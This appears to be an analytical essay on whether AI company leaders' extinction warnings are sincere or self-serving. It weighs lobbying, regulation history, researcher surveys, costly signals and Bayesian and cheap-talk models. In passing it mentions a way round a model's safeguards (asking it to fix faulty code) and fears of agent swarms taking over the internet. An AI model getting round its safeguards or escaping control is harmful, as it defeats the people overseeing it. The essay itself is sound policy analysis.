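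Anthropic shared a less strict draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes the objections of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The bill would have overridden much state law and, in Calvin's view, made it enormously hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including support for SB 53 and for export controls, which OpenAI has stopped supporting. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic looks after itself when it writes legislation. But small rivals would also benefit from not having to follow fifty different state laws, so the draft does little to support the claim that warnings and calls for a slowdown hold back competitors.

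Federal lobbying in the United States totaled $5.3 billion in 2025. Il Foglio treats the size of that figure as proof that companies are not paying for fewer rules, but the total doesn't show what any company lobbied for. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic reported an increase from $720,000 to just over $3 million. Together they accounted for roughly 0.1% of the 2025 total, while Meta alone spent about $26 million.

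Larger sums went to opposing sides in elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If warnings of doom were a joint effort to shut out competitors, it would be odd for Brockman and Anthropic to fund opposing groups. Anthropic might still be pursuing such a strategy alone.

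### Whom the rules would hit first

Defenders of Anthropic reply that rules aimed at the largest developers apply first to the companies asking for them. The thresholds in the California bills support this reply. So does Amodei's repeated request, noted by Lawfare, that regulation exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. In the worked example above, exempting the small company reversed the cost advantage.

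The government that Anthropic wanted to strengthen has also used its power against the company. In June 2026, two days after Amodei's proposals appeared, the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials objected to a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which turned out to be asking it to fix faulty code. Older models from Anthropic and OpenAI could find the same flaws. Amodei had asked for an orderly testing regime, and the shutdown showed him how much a government could hurt his company. He still called for more regulation three months later.

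Thresholds protect a start-up only while it stays small, and the rival a leader fears most is one about to reach the frontier. They may also fail to protect smaller companies that build products on open-weight models, which large developers give away. A rule that makes a developer monitor its model or withdraw it in an emergency suits Anthropic, which runs Claude on computers it controls, but Meta or Moonshot could hardly comply once people had downloaded a model. The American Conservative is right to see open models as a serious long-term challenge to the leading companies, and such rules could restrict these models without mentioning them.

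The competition claim is therefore most credible for limits on the pace of AI development, export controls and rules that open-weight developers cannot follow. It is least credible for the laws that Anthropic has helped to pass, which require large companies to publish documents and report accidents.

### Steam engines and railways

When Bąk asked about competition, Marciniak replied that the development of new technology had, as a rule, never been subject to any special control. People had feared the steam engine and the railway, but both had arrived anyway. He expected technology in the twenty-first century to develop "regardless of what we say". He accepted that governments could regulate it, but said he would not overestimate the effect.

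He is right that nobody planned the Industrial Revolution. But governments regulated both of his examples, usually after people had died. Early steam boilers exploded often. France required pressure tests and safety valves on high-pressure boilers in 1823. The United States passed a weak steamboat law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The 1852 law limited boiler pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, had inspectors test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences. The historian John G. Burke concluded in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that the 1852 law saved lives. Boilers still exploded, though, and an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people.

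Railways needed the state's permission from the beginning. A British company that wanted to build a major line normally needed its own act of Parliament, mainly so that it could buy land from unwilling owners. Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825 and passed another the next year. Parliament created railway inspectors in 1840 and two years later gave the government power to delay the opening of an unsafe line. In 1889, after a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh in Ireland, it required automatic brakes on passenger trains.

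Marciniak could answer that he was talking about stopping steam and railways, and that none of this stopped them. One British law came close to stopping a related machine, the steam road vehicle. From 1865, it limited these vehicles to four miles an hour on ordinary roads, or two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk in front. Parliament lifted the strictest limits only in 1896, by which time France and Germany were well ahead in making cars. Poor roads and competition from the railways also held back steam carriages, but the episode still suggests that a country can restrain a technology within its borders, and that the technology may then flourish elsewhere, as Marciniak would probably expect.

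AI is also harder to inspect than a boiler. An inspector in 1852 could read a gauge, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the AI frontier (Schneider, Lambert and Sun, *ModelTalk*). The New Indian Express makes a similar point about speed limits. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. A similar problem led the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to leave out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. This difficulty makes Marciniak's pessimism about limits on self-improvement more reasonable than his examples suggest.

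### Could limits that do not bind protect anyone?

Marciniak called attempts to limit AI globally inherently fruitless because powerful states and corporations have a vital interest in having it. This goes too far as a general rule. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although large companies made money from them. DuPont, the biggest producer, had backed international limits the year before and was working on substitutes. It may have supported limits for profit, like Yandle's bootleggers, but the danger was real and the treaty worked. AI is a harder case because a country that gave it up could fall behind in military power, which was not a risk with those chemicals.

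His pessimism also conflicts with his suspicion about motives. If nobody can make limits on AI work, the limits cannot shield Anthropic from competition, and Amodei has little to gain by demanding them. Marciniak could simply reply that Bąk asked about an *attempt* to eliminate competitors, and attempts can fail. But then Amodei would have to be shrewd enough to devise the scheme yet still not see that it could not succeed.

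Limits on AI may bind some companies and not others. Marciniak asked whether the technology giants had become international players comparable to medium-sized countries. If so, they might escape rules that a small company would have to follow. Regulation would then fail to reduce the danger but would still hold back start-ups. However, it would do little against the three rivals that were cutting prices in July 2026, because two belonged to American giants and the third was in China.

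Marciniak could also point to chip controls, the best available example of a policy that could hold back a competitor without a global agreement. They restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and one country can impose and at least partly enforce them without China's consent. Anthropic has publicly argued for them.

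## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

An executive can believe a warning that also brings in sales and rules that hurt rivals, so the commercial evidence cannot show whether the people who warn are sincere. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that they are, and calls the stories of corporate plotting "clearly false". He gives three reasons: experts outside the big AI companies worry as much as those inside, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be very stupid.

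Companies adopt stupid plans fairly often, so the last reason adds little. The other two depend on records that anyone can check. Alexander is not neutral, because he helped Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites, write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei joined a long discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had argued for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, also took part. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and MIRI (2014) described him as a member of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest threats.

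Alexander dates Amodei's concern about superintelligence destroying humanity to this discussion. The transcript MIRI published shows that Amodei took the danger seriously but was among the less alarmed people in the room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei found this a strange way for an AI to fail. He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would break down before doing any harm, because an unsafe AI may also not work very well. He also said he would be surprised if good design could not greatly reduce the risks.

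His 2016 paper with five colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is even calmer in tone. Amodei was working at Google by then. The paper is about accidents, and its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, or switch off its camera because it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. It mentions fears of extreme disasters but sets them aside as unnecessary for discussing the problem. The paper is good evidence that Amodei cared about safety, but it isn't a doom warning.

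The evidence from 2017 is closer to what Amodei says now. Alexander quotes a podcast from that July in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, said he worked mainly on safety and hoped organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander cites, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept answering, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, one of OpenAI's leaders saw talk of catastrophe as a distraction from business. Hedley's proposal resembles the agreement between companies that Amodei called for in 2026, so Amodei did not invent that idea to protect Anthropic's lead.

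In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine might wipe people out without malice, because it could use the same resources for some other goal, and he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The second part argued for regulation. Jimenez (2023), in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, points out that both appeared before OpenAI was founded. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, so he was part of the technology business but had no AI model to promote.

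This record makes it very hard to argue that Amodei or Altman made up the danger to sell a product, but it does not support Alexander's stronger claim that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" all along. In 2013 Amodei doubted a standard disaster story, and in 2015 Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. By September 2026 Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. An honest person would grow more worried as AI improved, so the change is not a sign of bad faith. But the urgency is the part of the warning that best suits a cynic's case, and the old documents are not evidence that it is sincere.

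### People with no model to sell

The marketing explanation fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio less well. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years until 2023, though he has had no such job since. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning the same year. He now leads a donor-funded non-profit that develops safer AI, so he has some stake in the subject but doesn't benefit from sales of ChatGPT or Claude.

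*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Hinton's is 10–20% and Bengio's is 20%, close to Amodei's 10–25%. LeCun's is below 0.01%, and he is the only one of the three prizewinners who runs an AI company, which Alexander values at $3 billion. If doom warnings sell AI, someone judging only by financial interests would expect his estimate to be the highest of the three. But LeCun dismissed these fears long before he founded the company, so his sincerity can be defended on the same grounds as Amodei's.

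Alexander also points to people who used to work at the companies. Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit and later put the chance of doom at about 50% once AI reaches human level. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

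But former employees who are not worried seldom make the news. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, is an exception. She objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove. Academics with nothing to sell disagree just as widely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are divided over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe") describes a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk of catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and some thought nobody knew enough to say.

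### The survey of 1,580 researchers

A large survey measures opinion better than a list of names. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run such a survey four times since 2016. For the latest, in December 2024, she and her colleagues wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. They published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), 2,052 people (10%) replied. The researchers removed those they had invited by mistake and analysed the other 1,580.

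The survey asked how likely future advances in AI were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one about people being unable to control advanced AI. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

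These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The response rate was 10%, and frightened people may have been more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. That is ten times the median in Grace's 2023 survey, which gives an idea of how much self-selection could matter.

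Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying people to take part and by describing the topic in their 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer in 2023, 5%, as everyone else, so enthusiasts did not produce that result. But only 15% of those invited took part that year, and the check may not apply to the 2024 survey, in which fewer people replied and the median doubled.

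Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised another objection, to how the 2023 survey framed the question. Someone asked for the probability of extinction has to give some number, and may say 5% to mean "hardly any". Researchers sound calmer when asked different questions. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In Grace's survey, 83% saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

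Alexander correctly reports that 72% of Grace's respondents wanted more research on AI safety. He leaves out their views on pace, the subject of Amodei's essay. When asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

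The survey probably includes too few insiders to confirm that outsiders worry as much as insiders do, because the frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which Grace drew her list. But the survey does show that Amodei's estimate is ordinary in his profession. If about half of a broad group of researchers, most of whom have no share in Anthropic, put the chance at 10% or more, he would hardly need to fake his own estimate.

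### What the warnings have cost

A costly signal is an act that supports a statement because someone who did not believe the statement would lose too much by doing it. Posting a warning on X is not a costly signal, since a liar can do it as easily as a believer. The strength of a signal depends on what the person expected to lose and what they might have gained in return.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is probably the clearest case of someone who believes his own warnings. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back, but Kokotajlo could not have known that when he refused. He has since built a career on forecasting AI's dangers, as head of the AI Futures Project, but if he had only wanted money, signing the agreement and keeping his shares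 would have been much safer.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is nearly as strong evidence. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. The exact sum is unclear, but employees usually earn their shares over several years, and Coxon joined only in 2026 and left about ten weeks before the company went public. He got a great deal of attention, which some people would value, but few would pay that much for it.

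These sacrifices are evidence of what Kokotajlo and Coxon believe, but not directly of what the people still running the companies believe. Coxon's account is useful there because he had just accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, and had good reason to add that their warnings were fake if he thought so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he said the opposite. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies were playing down the power of what they were making. Evan Hubinger agreed in almost the same words, but his agreement is weaker evidence because he has kept his job at Anthropic.

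The blogger Zvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from talking about extinction, through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. A company that used doom as marketing would presumably want its staff to join in, but companies also like to control their message, and one preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to keep employees quiet. Zvi also reports another resignation, by Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

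Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed 22 current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories and has published 12 interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at major AI laboratories") reports that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative, because it found interviewees through its own contacts. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

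Companies can send costly signals too. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Responding to the essay that December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

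That estimate measures how much time the world gains, but the strength of the signal depends on how much the company loses. The delay postpones sales and might let a rival get ahead. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use the idle computers for other work. Outsiders also cannot tell when the training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after it went public, when it had already raised its money. The delay therefore seems a weak signal, because a company that only wanted to look concerned could have accepted the same losses as one that really was.

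Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could be the more expensive promise, because it has no fixed end and keeps new products from most customers. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public is harder to judge, because the company gave selected organisations access.

### Why people who fear AI build it

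Many people find it suspicious that the companies warning of an AI catastrophe keep building AI. They reason that a company that believed its own warnings would stop.

Amodei answers, in remarks quoted by AFP, that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has looked for "a middle way". This reasoning, which Richard Seymour described in Jacobin, assumes that somebody will build powerful AI anyway and that the most advanced developer has a large influence on how safe it is.

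Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that the careful company gets a 30% chance of leading if it joins the race. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%). But if an extra competitor makes everybody hurry, and this adds four percentage points to both risks, the overall risk becomes 21%, and joining has made matters worse. A sincere person could reach either conclusion, depending on how much they think one more company speeds up the race.

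*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an earlier essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, so that they could take time to check their work instead of racing. OpenAI followed, and later Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Each new company could claim to be the careful one, but it also added a competitor. AFP reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, and within a year decided that neither was acting responsibly.

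People who agree about the danger disagree about what a conscientious company or employee should do. Alexander opposes the demand that they stop on their own because he fears that the companies left in the race would be those that care least about safety. Zvi replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that", and that resignations have drawn public attention to the danger. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. According to the report, he thinks the companies could stop unilaterally and exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement.

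The fact that executives keep building AI is therefore poor evidence that they are lying, because their theory implies that they should build it. The theory is also very convenient for people who want to run an AI company. An executive may have accepted it a little too easily and still be sincere about the danger.

### How insiders came to believe it

Some people may choose to work at AI companies because they fear AI. Amodei and Karnofsky, for example, were part of a small community that worried about AI at the time of the 2013 discussion, and both ended up at Anthropic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because they know less, or because people who aren't worried have less reason to study the subject. If worried people seek out these jobs, the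 alarm inside Anthropic is sincere, but it partly reflects whom the company attracts.

An essay in Prospect goes further and argues that the industry has come to believe its own publicity. According to the essay, Silicon Valley companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this view, "It is so dangerous" is another way of saying "We are so clever". The essay accepts that AI poses serious risks, from job losses to malicious use, but argues that talk of extinction distracts people from them.

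This explanation may fit younger employees, who joined an industry where people already told such stories about their work, but it fits the leaders less well. Amodei was discussing world-ending AI when he was a biophysicist, and Altman wrote his 2015 posts after reading a philosopher's book, before either had a company to glorify. They seem to have got the idea from a small intellectual movement and brought it into the industry. A defender of Prospect's explanation could reply that working in the industry may have made them surer of it, but an outsider would need a way to separate the effect of flattery from that of watching AI improve.

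### Sincere warnings and convenient dates

This evidence counts strongly against the version of the marketing claim in which executives invent a danger they don't believe in. Some warnings predate the companies, people with nothing to sell give similar estimates, and a former employee who attacked Anthropic still vouched for the sincerity of its fears. The deception would also require a great many people to keep a secret, since AFP reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the July petition asking the American government to help slow automated AI development.

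Amodei has worried about AI since at least 2013, so the worry alone doesn't explain why he published his essay on 12 September 2026. He gave new reasons in the essay, but he also had a share offering to prepare and a resignation to answer. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the industry's leaders want to slow a ruinously expensive race. All of these could have influenced him at once.

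The evidence therefore doesn't rule out the opportunism version, in which people voice a real fear when it suits them. Altman's record fits this version better than Amodei's does. Altman called AI humanity's greatest threat in 2015, but he has since gone back and forth on government licensing, and he complained about "doomer" talk five months before he backed Amodei's call to slow down. He may have changed his mind for good reasons each time, but a critic who accepts that he has always been afraid can still ask why he has said so only in some years.

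The side-effect version also still holds, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile account of the people who warn, combines the two remaining versions. It grants that most of them are sincere, and accuses Anthropic of offering a "commercially useful version" of their beliefs. The "cleverly conceived" campaign Marciniak describes could take the same form. The cleverness would lie in choosing the day and the wording, which companies do for most announcements, even when they are true.

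## What a warning is worth when the speaker profits from it

Even when an executive sincerely believes a warning, listeners have to decide how much to believe it. Marciniak advised people not to take the "black visions" too literally. His argument depends on the unstated assumption that a warning is poor evidence when the speaker gains from giving it. Such reasoning is sometimes sound, especially when the listener has little to go on except the speaker's word, though logic textbooks usually list it among the fallacies.

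### Judging a claim by its origin

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, and the tobacco industry later brought this up when other countries considered bans. The history is irrelevant because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and does not depend on what the Nazis believed.

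But Boudry argues that a claim's origin does matter when there is little independent evidence for it. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously, even though it could still be true.

On 7 September 2026, Pachocki warned about AI's "thought processes", and the next day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had a commercial interest in announcing the proof, but mathematicians can check it step by step, so that interest has no bearing on whether it is correct. Pachocki's warning depends partly on what he has seen inside OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check all of that, so it is fair to ask what he or his company might gain from the warning.

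People also accept claims because of their origin. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that we trust a move suggested by the chess computer Deep Blue because we know how its program searches for moves, although we could not do the search ourselves. Bąk similarly trusted the builders' warnings because they know their own systems. If that reasoning is allowed, Marciniak may also cite the source of a warning as a reason to doubt it.

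*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) explains that a belief's source is evidence that the belief is false only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it is wrong much more often than it is right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right about half the time, so learning that somebody got a belief from one is no evidence that the belief is false.

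Klement also describes an argument very like Bąk's, in which a belief is probably true if the best explanation for someone holding it is that the person is in touch with the facts. A critic can fairly answer by offering a better explanation. Marciniak's explanation is marketing. If he is right, the builders' alarm no longer supports the claim that AI is dangerous, but he has not shown that AI is safe.

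His appeal to marketing, though, can explain only why executives talk about danger, and the evidence suggests that many of them also believe in it. A critic who accepts their sincerity needs another explanation for the belief, such as that AI companies attract people who were already worried.

### Attacks on the speaker

An ad hominem argument is directed at the person making a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a "circumstantial" version, in which a critic says somebody's position rests on self-interest instead of good evidence. Its example is a factory owner's study showing that the factory's pollution is within legal limits. People may reject the study as self-serving, but it could still be sound.

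The philosopher Douglas Walton uses the same word for a conflict between what people say and what they do. In an example from *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010), a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child replies that the parent smokes too. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) treats the charge that a speaker has something to gain as a separate type, "bias".

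AI executives are criticized both for profiting from AI and for building what they warn about. Walton notes that a parent who smokes but tells a child not to can explain the conflict by saying that nicotine is addictive. Amodei explains his own by saying that others would build AI anyway. The parent might also show the child evidence of diseased lungs, which the child would be foolish to ignore just because the parent smokes.

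One of the critical questions Walton uses to evaluate these attacks is whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility. Amodei's account of the July break-in hardly does, since independent investigators confirmed the facts. His fear that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months depends on it much more, because few readers can judge how quickly unreleased models are improving. A critic who cites Amodei's shares in Anthropic therefore has a better case against the forecast than against the account of the break-in.

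Walton also asks whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's credibility is open to question. Marciniak mostly kept to the second, weaker conclusion, and Walton treats even that as provisional. A lawyer can reasonably make a court doubt a witness who often lies, but the doubt loses its force if a recording confirms the testimony.

### The size of the discount

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the discount should be. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

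odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ chance of a warning if there is none).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that the company would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real. How much a warning should change the listener's estimate then depends on how often the company would warn about a model that was not dangerous.

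| Chance of a warning without danger | Likelihood ratio | True warnings per 1,000 models | False warnings per 1,000 models | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 90% | 1 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and the company that makes them warns about 90 of those 100. If it also warns about 90 of the 900 harmless models, half of its warnings are true. A company that likes the publicity might warn about 540 harmless models, and then only one warning in seven is true. If the company is just as likely to warn about a harmless model as a dangerous one, the listener learns nothing from a warning and should still put the chance of danger at 10%.

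A marketing motive can therefore make a warning worthless, but it does not by itself make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. This is easy to miss when someone hears the warning first and learns about the motive later. Suppose a warning raises a person's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%, and the person then discovers that the company warns about most of its models. The estimate should fall to 14%. This drop only reverses most of an increase that the warning never justified, though it feels like learning that the model is safer.

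The exception is a company that warns more often when there is *no* danger, which makes it anti-reliable in Klement's sense. If it would warn 30% of the time about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a harmless one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a warning should lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. A company might behave like this if it used frightening language to make weak models sound powerful and kept quiet about dangerous ones to avoid regulators. Keeping quiet is plausible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company that hides real dangers is anti-reliable only if it is more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one, and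 the complaint is not evidence of that.

Listeners usually don't know how often a company would raise a false alarm. Someone who thinks that rates of 10% and 60% are equally likely should use the average, 35%, which gives a probability of danger of about 22% after a warning. To ignore the warning completely, the listener would have to be sure that the company would have given it even if there were no danger.

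Even a sincere warning can be as uninformative as a cynic's if the speaker fears every new model and would warn about all of them. Amodei's long record of worrying about AI is good evidence that he means what he says, but it also suggests he might have said something alarming in 2026 whatever the models were like. His change of mind about slowing down, in the September essay, is more informative because it would have been less likely without the developments he cited.

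Several warnings can add up, but only to the extent that they are independent. Two independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability from 10% to 20%. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay soon after he published it, so they were partly reacting to him, and all three sell AI. Their agreement should count for less than agreement among three people who reached the same view separately. Hinton and Bengio have no model to sell, so the marketing motive is no reason to discount their warnings, though a listener might still doubt their judgment.

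### What an interested speaker can still convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk", as opposed to a costly signal, when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on what the speaker says, when the two want somewhat different things. It finds that the speaker can still convey information, but only roughly, and can convey more when their interests are closer.

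Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant to show how a speaker's interests affect what a listener can learn from her. If she and the employer both want her in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claims about it. If she wants to seem only slightly more able than she is, because she doesn't want a job she can't do, the employer can learn something about her ability, but not its exact level.

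*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives equations for a simple version of this model, which one can apply to AI warnings. Suppose the danger of an AI system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the figure. The public wants to estimate it correctly, and the company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high. Each side dislikes large misses from its target much more than small ones.

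The company cannot credibly announce an exact figure, because it would add 10 points if people believed it, 20 if they learned to subtract 10, and so on. But it can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 30. People who hear "below" will estimate 15, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above" will estimate 65. A company whose true figure is 30 would like them to think 40, which is equally far from both estimates. With a lower figure it prefers 15, because 65 is further from what it wants people to believe, and with a higher figure it prefers 65. It therefore has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the danger is on.

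The company could credibly distinguish three levels of danger if it wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, but it could not credibly convey anything about the danger if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more.

This gives a fairly exact meaning to Marciniak's advice not to take the warnings too literally. A listener can doubt an executive's percentage or date and still conclude that the danger is probably relatively high. This holds only if the company wants limited alarm. If it wanted the public to be as frightened as possible whatever the truth, it would be like the applicant who always wants the better-paid job. The lawsuit, the protests and the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5 suggest that too much alarm is bad for an AI company, so its interests probably partly overlap with the public's.

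Wolitzky's lecture also describes a seller who is willing to lie to make a sale but can still be honest about which of two products is better, because either sale pays the same. By the same reasoning, a company that always wants to sound alarming might be believable about which of two dangers is worse, as long as it gains equally from either answer. AI companies probably don't gain equally, because they can sell protection against hacking but have little to sell against loss of control. A company that ranks hacking first therefore deserves a little more suspicion than one that ranks loss of control first.

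All cheap talk models also have an outcome in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this is an absurd prediction when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, and they note that real people seem to lie less than the theory suggests they should. Still, the possibility is a reason to be careful with blanket cynicism, because if the public treated every warning from an AI company as advertising, a company could not alert people to a real danger just by telling them about it.

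### Reassurance from people with something to sell

The same calculation applies to people who say that AI is safe. Suppose again that the probability of danger is 10%, and that a company would call a harmless model safe 90% of the time. If it would call only 10% of dangerous models safe, its reassurance should lower the probability of danger to about 1%. If it would call 60% of them safe, the probability should fall only to 7%, and if it would call 90% of them safe, the probability should stay at 10%.

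Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg had commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown, so their opposition should be discounted as much as Amodei's support for one. The same applies to Nick Clegg's scepticism when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Swoboda and colleagues report that he questioned speculative predictions about AI's abilities and wanted attention focused on present problems.

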